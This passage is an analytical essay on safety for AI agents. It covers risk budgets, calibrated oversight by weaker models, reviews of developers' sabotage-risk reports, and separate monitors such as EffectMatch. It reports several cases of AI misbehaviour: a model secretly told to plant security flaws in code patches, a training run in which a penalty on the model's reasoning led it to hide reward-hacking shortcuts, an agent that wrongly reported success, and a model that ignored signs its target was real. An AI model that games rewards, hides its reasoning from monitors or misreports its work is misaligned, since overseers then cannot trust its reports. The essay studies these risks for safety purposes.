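A separate list of open consequences helps because agents lose details when they summarize long histories or hand their work to other agents. An agent that remembered everything it had done and seen, and reasoned about it perfectly, would not need the list because it could work out what was still open whenever it had to make a decision.

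Pakhomov and colleagues tested whether language models use this kind of information. They stopped agents at 319 points where the agent had stored a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. In some runs they added a note identifying the mistaken action, the correct value and the fact that the wrong value was still in place. In others they added a note of the same length with no useful content. The models got 66% of the next few values right with the informative note and 51% with the empty one. The informative note resembles an entry in a record of open consequences, and the models benefited from it without a special decision-maker.

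The reward still has to give the agent a reason to settle what is in the record, such as a door it left open. It is safer to penalize the actual loss, such as the missing €360, and use the record only as information. A penalty for every open entry would also reward the agent for not opening entries or for closing them without doing the work. Even with a penalty on the actual loss, an agent may under-report its own mistakes, so this is not an argument for letting only the agent write in the record.

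Current models also don't always act sensibly on the information they have. In three simulated household runs with ADF-EA, an agent put an object in a cabinet or box, but evidence of the result never arrived. Across these runs, the agents asked four times to repeat the action, despite feedback on what the system had and had not verified. ADF-EA blocked each request using a gate, which is an optional addition to a memory.

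### Endless growth, disputed causes and early closing

An agent that opened an entry for everything it changed would soon have a list too long to be useful. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of open entries equals the number opened per day times the average number of days each stays open. An agent that opens 100 a day and settles them in three days on average has about 300 open at any time. But if 1% of entries never close, the list grows by one a day for as long as the agent runs. A long list also makes exact planning impractical, since 20 entries that can each be open or closed have more than a million combinations.

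The designer can keep the list short by leaving out actions that only read information, which usually need no entry. On Waghmare and Sufi's list, 333 of the 536 tools are of this kind. An entry can also close when its effect stops mattering. In ADF-EA, the cabinet has to be open only until the object is verifiably inside, so a door that swings shut afterwards doesn't create a new entry. Deadlines can keep entries from staying open forever, provided that someone takes over the matter when a deadline is missed. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, if the evidence of recovery doesn't arrive in time, the bond stays locked and the case goes to arbitration or to an outcome fixed in the contract. Deleting old entries to shorten the list would only hide the problem. Leaving out small effects is more reasonable, although many small risks can add up.

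**Disputed causes.** It may be unclear whether the agent caused an effect at all. Perhaps the agent correctly refunded €40 and a colleague sent the other €360. An entry opened before each action is good evidence of what the agent did, but much weaker evidence of what resulted. In Huang and Lim's tests on 200 failed runs, the system's first guess about which event caused the problem was right 68% of the time. They treat such guesses as hypotheses until a check or replay supports them.

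Often the agent can act before anyone establishes the cause. The customer has €360 too much no matter who sent it, and the accounts department can ask for the money back while it investigates. This is a good reason to keep the cause and the person responsible in separate fields. The cause matters more when somebody has to pay. Bindschaedler and colleagues let a claim settle automatically if the service provider has signed the evidence or anyone can check it independently. If the evidence comes only from the agent's operator, the claim goes to an arbitrator. Automatic settlement works only if somebody challenges false claims. In a simulation with inflated claims and no challengers, losses were about five times as high as normal.

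The most serious objection is probably that an entry may be closed too soon, which can be worse than having no entry. In the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, some runs had a falsified history in which the agent appeared to have stored the correct value, although the wrong one was still in place. The models that took over then got 44% of the next values right, compared with 50% when the history still showed the error. Seeing the correct value therefore doesn't by itself explain why the informative note helped the models that received it. The comparison is imperfect, because the note arrived as a message from the user, while the false entry appeared as the agent's own action.

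A second experiment used everyday apps with a database behind them. The researchers varied whether a change had really happened and whether the agent's receipt reported success or failure. When the change had not happened, a false report of success cut the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When it had happened, a false report of failure cut the share from 49% to 38%, so wrongly keeping an entry open also does harm. In ADF-EA's three household runs with missing evidence, the object was already in place, but the agents gave up because they could not confirm it.

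A closing condition should therefore describe the state of the world, and the agent should check it against evidence other than the receipt for the action. For the refund, that evidence is the bank statement and the approval email. The agent should also keep closed entries on file so that it can reopen them. If the customer's €350 later bounces, the accounts department will need to know what it was for.

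## Residual risk and how it adds up over many actions

A refund agent that has settled every entry in its record may still get the next refund wrong. Safety engineers call the risk that remains after precautions *residual risk*. The usual definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which is written for people who write safety standards. Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be.

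Every product has some residual risk, so the guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because the word "safe" suggests that nothing can go wrong.

Residual risk also includes harm that nobody has foreseen. IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, quotes an ISO note that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". A consequence left out of every estimate, such as the cat's escape, is therefore still part of the residual risk.

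### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It sets no numerical limit, and the level depends on what is achievable, what the product is for and what further protection would cost. People should review the level when better protection becomes affordable. For example, now that Railway lets customers undo any deletion for 48 hours, a hosting service where one command permanently destroys a database would be hard to defend.

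The guide also ranks the ways to reduce risk. Designers should first remove the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. For a software agent, these steps might be an access token that cannot delete anything, a requirement that a person approve deletions, and a warning in the documentation.

Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013) distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user's. Somebody has to answer for each, and the ISO term for this role is *risk owner*, which IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* gives as the person or entity "with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". Information security guidance from ISO/IEC (2022) includes approval by risk owners and acceptance of the residual risk in risk treatment planning.

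An agent can estimate a risk, but it is poorly suited to own one because it cannot pay for the damage or answer to the people it harms. A human owner can only accept a risk they know about. PocketOS's founder didn't know that his token could be used to delete the company's data, so he never accepted that risk.

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act makes this judgment a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. They must reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is judged acceptable. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rule from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A general coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

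### Why small risks add up

Article 9 is right to mention the overall risk separately, because many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If an agent takes 1,000 independent actions and each has a 0.1% chance of causing damage, the chance of at least one damaging action is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If each of the 1,000 actions in a run has a 0.1% risk of causing damage, a reviewer who approves every action with a risk of 0.1% or less would approve them all, and some damage would probably occur by the end. Keeping the chance of any damage in the whole run below 5% would require a limit of about 0.005% per action, which is twenty times stricter.

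Current agents are far from this. In the email, calendar and ticket tests of *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made an unauthorized change in 4.1% of successful runs where the request was clear. At that rate, an agent that completes 100 such tasks has about a 98% chance of making at least one unauthorized change, though many of these changes would be harmless.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If all 1,000 actions depend on the same reading of an ambiguous instruction, and that reading has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of any damage is only 0.1%, but a wrong reading would make all 1,000 actions damaging. The expected number of damaging actions is one in both cases, so an owner who can absorb a single accident may prefer independent failures. Copies of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, which makes large clusters of accidents more likely.

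An agent that maximizes expected value already accounts for the sum of these risks if its model and reward include the damage. If each action earns €1 and carries a 0.1% chance of a €500 loss, it is worth €0.50 on average, and 1,000 of them are worth €500. This is a reasonable way to treat damage like cracked lamps. But if the agent could lose the only copy of a company's customer records, the owner may want to limit the chance of that happening at any point in the whole run, however much the agent earns.

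### Dividing a risk budget

Engineers express such a limit as a *chance constraint*:

P(damage at any point in the run) ≤ δ

Here δ is the *risk budget*, such as 5%. Planning with this constraint directly is difficult because the risk of each step depends on the others. A simpler method gives step i its own limit δᵢ and requires

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ δ

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the agent stays within its budget whether or not the failures are independent. Dividing 5% equally among 1,000 steps gives the 0.005% above.

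But dividing the budget equally is wasteful. Suppose a robot has to carry a box past a vase and then across an open floor, with a risk budget of 5%. If each part gets 2.5%, the robot has to creep past the vase, while even its fastest route across the floor has a risk of only 0.1%. In 2008, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed a method called *iterative risk allocation*. The planner starts with some division of the budget and finds the best plan within those limits. It then moves unused risk to steps where the limit constrains the plan, and plans again. Here, the part near the vase could end up with as much as 4.9%, so the robot could pass the vase a little faster without exceeding 5% overall.

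This planner spends its budget on predicted risk. Another approach subtracts harm as it occurs and carries the remaining budget as part of the state. In *Sauté RL*, which Aivar Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, the agent starts with a safety budget d. If we leave out discounting, the fraction z that remains after each step is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ/d

where cₜ is the safety cost of that step. The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least 0 and a large penalty once z falls below 0. Because z is in the state, a standard learning algorithm can learn to take more care as the budget runs down. An agent that may cause up to €50 of damage in a day can drive briskly through a warehouse in the morning, but should slow down once it has caused €45 of damage, even if the warehouse looks exactly the same.

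Sauté RL is designed to keep every run within the limit. A limit on average damage would be weaker, since an average of €50 a day allows €500 of damage on one day if the agent causes none on the next nine. Like a list of open consequences, the remaining budget records the effects of past actions in a form that an ordinary planner can use.

Both kinds of budget have weaknesses that matter for software agents:

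- **Leftover budget is free to spend.** An agent with 5% left before its last action can accept a 5% chance of disaster to save a few seconds. The reward should therefore count the damage as well, so that the budget acts only as an upper limit.
- **Someone has to decide when the budget starts again.** If an agent gets a new 5% budget every hour, the chance of damage in a day can reach 71%. If it starts ten subagents and each has its own 5%, the chance that at least one does damage can reach 40%. The budget has to cover everything the agent starts.
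- **A budget for actual harm gives no warning of a single disaster.** An agent that has never deleted a database still has its full budget just before it deletes one.
- **The agent spends nothing on risks it doesn't foresee.** An omitted consequence has an estimated probability of zero, so the agent can take the same unrecognized risk a thousand times without using up any of its allowance.

Tests can help check the estimates, but confirming that a risk is very small takes many trials. Showing with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below 0.005% takes about 60,000 independent trials without damage. That many trials may be possible for a simulated refund, but hardly for moving a particular company's database.

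### Raising caution after harm

An agent can also adjust its caution according to what has happened so far, without estimating the probability of damage in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, describes a method of this kind for language-model agents, called Calibrated Collective Oversight. A strong model scores each possible action a for usefulness, U(a). A panel of weaker models, the overseers, scores the same actions for qualities such as honesty or safety. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

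U(a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a default action that the method assumes to be harmless. This is similar to the AUP penalty, with the overseers' scores in place of auxiliary rewards.

The method then changes λ after every step:

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm that the owner will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With α at 0.05 and η at 1, one harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful one, which is a harm rate of one in 20, or 5%.

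Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and λ̄ is a value so high that the agent always takes the default action. The proof is short. Once λ reaches λ̄, the agent does no harm and λ falls again, so λ can never exceed λ̄ + η. But every harm above the tolerated rate pushes λ up, so there can be only so many of them. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. It does require the overseers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. If they gave a harmful action exactly the same scores as the default, the penalty would be 0 and no λ could stop the agent.

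The guarantee is loose at first. With λ₀ at 0, λ̄ at 1, η at 0.1 and α at 5%, it allows a harm rate of up to 16% over the first 100 steps.

#### Results in games and in code

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

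| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed fairly close to the target in both games, though the 5% target was slightly too strict to meet within 100 steps, as the formula would suggest. A 15% target did not reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but it cut reward by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*.

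The loss behind these percentages counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful option available, so an agent with only bad options incurred no loss for choosing the best of them. Another call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged what counted as a violation, and the default action was whichever one it judged least harmful. The owner of a real agent would rarely have such a convenient default.

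A second experiment used 300 real programming problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, and half the time the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers saw each patch along with four random files from the project. With a 5% target, the method chose a flawed patch in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55.0% without oversight. But meeting the target gave up most of the benefit of the more thorough patches. The method solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% when it always chose the quickest patch.

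Adjusting λ partly solves the problem of choosing it in advance, and it helped most when conditions changed. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the method chose flawed patches 6.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. In a small simulated world where wildlife was dense in summer and sparse in winter, the method earned a reward of 70, while AUP with a fixed λ earned 62 at about the same rate of harm.

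#### What the loss leaves out

The method can respond only to reported harm. If reviewers notice half of the harmful actions, the method keeps the reported rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. It also counts each unnoticed harm as a harmless action, which makes the agent slightly less cautious.

Late reports are less of a problem if they arrive within a fixed time. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D steps adds at most D/T to the bound over T steps. With a delay of 50 steps, that is 5 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000. The guarantee does not cover harm that surfaces after the limit. Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August, and a busy agent can take many steps in seven months.

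A long clean record can also make the agent reckless. The basic rule sets no lower limit for λ, so with α at 0.05 and η at 1, a hundred clean steps take λ from 0 to −5. A negative λ turns the penalty into a bonus for actions that the overseers score differently from the default. In the programming experiment, the researchers stopped λ from falling below 0. This version is better, and the proof still works.

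The main limitation is that α is an average rate. A 5% target allows 50 harmful actions in 1,000, whereas a 5% chance constraint allows only a 5% chance of any harm at all. An owner could set α to 0.005%, but after one harm it would take 19,999 harmless steps to bring the average back to the target, and the method would learn only from the accidents it was supposed to prevent. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend monitoring individual actions. It seems most useful for frequent, repairable mistakes, such as needless comments on a customer's ticket.

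### When the risk is low because the agent is weak

Developers can't wait for an AI model to cause a catastrophe and then adjust λ, so they have to argue from other evidence that the residual risk is acceptable. Outside reviewers have begun to check these arguments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's.

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". This judgment rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence against frequent disasters but weak evidence against rare ones. It also depends on people noticing what goes wrong. The break-in that Anthropic found in August involved an early version of this model, and nobody knew about it in March. It happened in a test and was no catastrophe,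 so it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered newer models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and raised its rating for that risk too. Because the gap had gone unnoticed, earlier estimates of the residual risk were based on a safeguard that was partly missing.

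In October, METR published its review of the misalignment rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

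A model's inability to cause harm offers less reassurance as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model attempts something catastrophic in a given year, and a 1% chance that the attempt would succeed. The risk for that year is 0.01%. If a later model is just as likely to try but has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk is 0.5%, fifty times as high, although its alignment is no worse. To keep the risk at 0.01%, the developer would have to show that the chance of an attempt had fallen to 0.02%, which is much harder than showing that a weak model would fail.

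The change may also come with little notice. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its report, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

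The same reasoning applies to ordinary side effects. If an owner gives a careless agent an administrator's password, an accident might do a hundred times as much damage. If the agent also works ten times as fast, the chance of an accident per action has to be a thousand times lower to keep the daily risk the same. An agent that was acceptable at 0.1% per action would have to reach 0.0001%, and its owner would need about three million trials without an accident to confirm it.

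Under Guide 51, the designer has to keep reducing a risk until it is tolerable. AI developers have been reluctant to bind themselves to this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The owner of a single software agent has an easier choice, since they can take away the password until someone has shown that the agent can be trusted with it.

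## Whether monitoring must be separate from planning

An owner who takes away an agent's password still has to find out what the agent does with the access it keeps. A *monitor* is a process that compares what happened with what someone expected or allowed, and can report a mismatch or halt the agent. An agent could also make this comparison itself, as part of its planning. The main argument for a separate monitor runs as follows:

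1. The planner's model omits some consequences of the agent's actions.
2. A check that uses the same model omits them too.
3. Comparing the world before and after an action can reveal changes that no prediction contained.
4. Therefore, a check with its own evidence can catch consequences that the planner misses.

Few would dispute that models omit things, such as a household cat or a second use for an access token. It is less clear that a check that relies on a model must share its omissions, or that a comparison can find them without a model of its own. The conclusion is also fairly narrow, since it concerns evidence and does not settle whether the agent needs a separate memory or an extra term in its objective.

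### Checks that share the planner's model

*Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005) describes how the robot Shakey monitored its plans in 1972. Before each action, a program called PLANEX tested which conditions held, working backwards through the plan from the goal, and then performed whichever action should come next. It could skip work already done and repeat an action that had failed. But if the planner's model was wrong about what an action achieved, PLANEX could repeat that action forever. It also tested only the conditions that the rest of the plan relied on, so it would have missed any side effect that didn't change those conditions.

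Still, a check that uses the planner's model can sometimes detect what the model omits. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot agent a physics simulator that lacked whole mechanisms, such as glue, wind and the heating of water. The agent writes down what each step of its plan should achieve, then checks for that result after the step. If the result probably did not occur, the agent stops and can revise its plan or its model. For example, a simulator without glue predicts that lifting one of two touching blocks leaves the other behind. If both blocks rise together, the prediction is wrong, and the agent can add glue to the model.

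The robot detects the glue because it already tracks the positions of the blocks, but a cat's escape changes nothing the robot tracks. The second premise therefore holds only for consequences that don't affect anything the model represents.

In five simulated settings, the agent completed all 25 runs, while three other agents based on the same language model completed 16, 14 and 16. This is good evidence for learning a model through experiments, but it doesn't show how much the monitoring contributed, because Liang and colleagues didn't test the agent without monitoring. They did test it without its method for fitting physical quantities, which reduced its score to 20, and without explicit estimates of uncertainty, which reduced it to 21.

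The same experiments show that monitoring cannot prevent some failures. One task was to release balloons tied to a box so that the box settled at a certain height. The two weakened versions of the agent failed 5 of their 10 runs, each time because a balloon burst on the ceiling. A check after the release would have detected the burst, but only a better prediction could have prevented it.

### What a comparison of states can reveal

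Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built copies of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and recorded all the data in them before and after each run. One task asks an agent to delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the correctly filed one. An agent that does both but also deletes somebody else's file has met every stated requirement, yet it scores zero. Comparing the before and after data reveals the extra deletion, even if nobody predicted which file an agent might delete.

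On 224 such tasks, nine mostly small or inexpensive models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100. These scores combine unfinished work with unexplained changes, so they don't show how common side effects were. But the comparison doesn't rely on the agent's own account, which can be wrong. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the wrong commands to organize some files, received empty responses and concluded that it had succeeded.

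A comparison is more useful if it happens before a change becomes permanent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, designed a system called EffectMatch that does this for databases. Suppose a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database also has a *trigger*, a rule that automatically adds a notification when the invoice changes. EffectMatch runs the command in a transaction that it can still cancel, and compares two lists:

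- approved changes: invoice 4711 goes from "pending" to "paid";
- actual changes: invoice 4711 goes from "pending" to "paid", and a new notification appears.

The lists differ, so EffectMatch cancels both changes, even though the database reported success. If EffectMatch can't confirm that its list of actual changes is complete, it doesn't count the action as a success, and any steps that depend on that action have to wait.

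To test whether a check before execution could do as well as one afterward, the researchers prepared 38 pairs of cases. In each pair, one case was clean and the other had a hidden effect, but everything visible before execution was the same. An approver that sees only this information has to make the same decision for both. If it allows x of the clean cases, it can stop at most 38 − x of the hidden effects. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 clean cases and stopped 30 hidden effects, which is the maximum. A comparison after execution allowed all 38 clean cases and caught all 38 hidden effects.

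A more intelligent approver could have beaten the limit only with more information, which it could have gotten by reading the database's triggers first. The limit came from what the approver could see, so the result doesn't rule out better planning.

EffectMatch also outperformed simpler safeguards. On three database tasks, it rejected all 27 results with planted hidden faults, while a rule that checks the visible command accepted them all. On twelve business tasks, EffectMatch let through none of the 117 wrong results, while cancelling whenever a tool reported an error let through all of them. When the researchers switched off EffectMatch's comparison but left the other checks running, all 144 wrong results went through.

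These results assume that someone has already decided exactly what to approve. The researchers worked out the approved changes by hand for these fifteen tasks, and took them from earlier correct runs in a larger test with 206 tasks. A real owner who asks an agent to mark an invoice as paid may not know whether the notification is wanted. The faults were also artificial. When three agent setups worked on six tasks by themselves, all 108 runs produced the approved result, so EffectMatch had nothing to catch.

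### Monitoring as an action with a price

Even if comparisons are useful, the planner could decide for itself when to make them. Boutilier (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, develops this idea with a driver who plans to go from A to C through B. The road from B to C may be closed, and the driver can pay to find out. The expected value of checking at B is

EVOI(B) = Pr(B) · (v(π_B) − v(π_fail))

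Pr(B) is the probability that the road has closed by then, v(π_B) is the value of the best alternative route from B, and v(π_fail) is the value of driving into the closure and then finding a way around it. If these are 0.1, 8 and 5, checking is worth 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 0.3. The driver should check when the effort of checking reduces the trip's value by less than 0.3.

The driver could also check at A, where the best alternative is worth 12. If any closure would happen before the driver sets out, checking at A is worth 0.1 × (12 − 5) = 0.7 without a later check, but only 0.1 × (12 − 8) = 0.4 if the driver will check at B anyway. The value of each check depends on the others, so the driver has to plan them together. Boutilier does this with a partially observable Markov decision process, which also allows for checks that give wrong answers.

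The method extends easily to side effects. Suppose a robot estimates a 5% chance that it knocked over a plant, and that standing the plant up immediately would save 10. Looking back then has an expected benefit of 0.5. The planner can also value independent evidence, such as a camera in the hall or a report from EffectMatch, which added about a millisecond to a typical business task. An ideal planner would use such evidence whenever the expected benefit outweighed the resources it used, so forcing it to check more often would only make it worse off. If a check has an expected benefit of 0.3 but uses resources worth 0.5, the planner loses 0.2 every time it has to make one.

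A serious objection to a separate monitor is that if monitoring is just an action with benefits and drawbacks, there is no more reason to build a separate component for it than for any other action, such as opening a door.

The objection describes an ideal planner, but real planners have limited time. Boutilier's exact method took 2.7 hours to solve a problem with three steps, and it was still running after 21 hours on another three-step problem. Computers are much faster now, but each extra condition doubles the number of states, so a plan with 400 conditions has 2⁴⁰⁰ states. Boutilier therefore lets an ordinary planner choose the route and works out separately when to check each condition. This took under six seconds on the first problem and came within 5% of the best possible value on average, though it lost 14 to 17% in the worst case. The time saved is a practical reason to separate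 the two calculations, but both still use the same model.

### Why the planner may never look

Boutilier assumes that the planner already knows how likely each condition is to fail, how bad a failure would be, how good the alternatives are and how accurate each check is. The planner has none of these numbers for a consequence that its model omits.

A planner that decides when to monitor will neglect outcomes that its model leaves out. For example, when the robot props the front door open, there is a 2% chance that the cat escapes, with a loss of 1,000 if it does. If looking outside immediately gives the household an even chance of getting an escaped cat back, looking is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10. But the robot's model gives the escape a probability of zero, so the robot values looking at zero and will not look, however little effort it takes.

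A planning robot could put a general value on looking around, based on how often it has found something unexpected. That would help, but an agent that never looks will have no record of surprises and so no reason to start looking. Someone has to make it look. For example, the owner could require an inspection after one task in twenty, chosen at random. If 2% of tasks leave something unexpected behind, 50 inspections will find one case on average. There is still a 36% chance that they find none, so the owner shouldn't drop the requirement after a short run of clean inspections.

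Inspecting only where the model predicts problems would also give a misleading estimate. For example, a robot that inspects only fragile objects may find the vases it has broken but miss any harm to a cat. Inspections must therefore be at least partly independent of the planner's predictions.

### Where to look

The monitor cannot watch everything either. EffectMatch detects only changes within a boundary its operators set in advance. If that boundary covers only the invoice table, EffectMatch will miss the notification. Agent-Diff records complete tables, but its copies of the office services leave out internal effects such as notifications and analytics, so an agent that accidentally notified a thousand people could get a perfect score.

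In 2005, Fritz traced the question of what to monitor to 1986 work by Doyle and colleagues and wrote that it still had no satisfactory answer. Doyle and colleagues suggested considering how uncertain a condition is, how much later actions depend on it, how important it is and how easily the agent could recover. A planner needs a model to judge any of these factors.

But knowing where to look is easier than predicting what will change there. EffectMatch's operators had to include the notification table, but didn't have to foresee that changing an invoice would add something to it. Similarly, someone who counts the household's pets before and after each errand needs to know that there is a cat, but not how it might get out.

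How much a monitor adds depends on whether it misses the same consequences as the planner. Suppose the planner fails to predict 10 out of 100 consequences, and the monitor fails to detect 20. If these failures are independent, both will miss only about 2 of the 100. If the monitor's 20 failures include all 10 of the planner's, the monitor catches nothing that the planner missed. This can happen even when the monitor is a completely separate program.

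Fairly simple guides can also show where to look. *SABER* (Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of language-model agents on customer service and programming tasks, and separated steps that change the environment from steps that don't. For the best models, each additional deviation in a step that changes the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. If an agent would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, a 92% cut in the odds lowers its success rate to about 24%. Deviations in other steps made little or no difference.

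The contrast arises partly because the customer service benchmark scores agents on the final state of a database, which only state-changing steps can alter directly. Even so, the study supports checking these steps first. The researchers built a safeguard that checks state-changing steps, prompts the model to reflect before taking them and removes outdated material from its context. This raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate by a relative 28% on airline tasks, 11% on retail tasks and 7% on programming tasks. The gains suggest that a planner can catch many of its own mistakes without a separate observer if it stops to check.

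An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *SABER* (2026), evaluates coding agents by their actions and the state of the project they leave behind. It found that to be safe, a model must plan carefully and preserve the rest of the project, as well as be willing to refuse unsafe requests.

Better planning can accomplish more if the agent knows what its tools do. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool by whether it only computes, reads information, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. The labels also state which data a tool reads and changes, and whether using it twice has the same result as using it once. A program can then check automatically whether an agent asked before taking irreversible actions, avoided repeating actions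 such as payments, and read the current data before changing it.

Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B deleted something or sent a message without confirmation 94 times in one set of tests. Training on correct examples raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, from 52% to 81% on unfamiliar ones, and from 74% to 83% on shopping tasks with new tools. Asking for confirmation carried over only partly to the new tools, apparently because the models had learned to associate it with particular tool names. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

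This training reduces the need for a monitor, but it also shows the danger of a shared model, because the training examples and the automatic check rely on the same labels. If the label for a calendar tool omitted that the tool also emails every guest, an agent could learn to use it without asking, and the check would not detect the mistake.

### Memory, objective or observer

The argument from omitted consequences gives little support to a separate *memory* of open consequences. Such a list can contain only what somebody has noticed, and Boutilier's planner already keeps a running estimate of which conditions hold. Real agents benefit from a list for a different reason, which is that they lose track of things, as with the overpaid refund.

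However, the monitor does need a memory. It needs a copy of the earlier state to compare the world before and after an action, and its findings have to reach whatever acts next. In one test, the researchers removed EffectMatch's stored verdict after it had detected a mismatch. In all 20 runs, the system then went ahead with a step that depended on the bad result, which it never did when the verdict was left in place.

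The case for adding a term to the *objective* is even weaker. If the agent computes an impact penalty from its own model, the penalty leaves out any consequence that the model omits. According to the theorems on goal uncertainty, an agent with a good distribution over goals would already plan cautiously without the extra term.

A designer could instead base the penalty on what a monitor finds. The penalty would then include the loss of the cat, but the agent would also gain from anything that made the monitor find less. A before-and-after comparison is particularly unsuitable as a penalty because it uses the starting state as its baseline, and that baseline gave the agent in the sushi world a reason to interfere. If the comparison only produces a report for the owner, the worst result is a false alarm about missing sushi.

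Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) warns about penalties that affect an agent's own reports. The relevant passage, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related words, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

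Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking, when the solutions showed it was growing. This was one small run, but it shows why an agent's account of its work cannot replace inspecting the work itself. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about EffectMatch. If the agent could decide which changes count as approved, or report the actual changes itself, the check would be only "self-attestation".

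The argument therefore supports an *observer* with its own evidence and some freedom to look where the planner would not. It is better to give the observer the plan too, as long as it doesn't treat the plan as proof of what happened. Fritz was skeptical of monitors without access to an agent's internal state, because they have to guess what the agent is doing and discard useful information.

The argument also does not show that the observer should be able to halt the agent, because an ideal planner would respond sensibly to a report that its action had gone wrong. The power to halt matters if the agent may ignore such a report, as Claude Mythos 5 often ignored clear signs that its target was real. How much a halt can prevent depends on when it happens. EffectMatch can cancel a database change that it is still holding, but for many outside services it can only report the damage and stop the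 next step.

### What false alarms cost

An observer with the power to halt can also stop actions that are perfectly fine. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, and that a monitor detects 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them;
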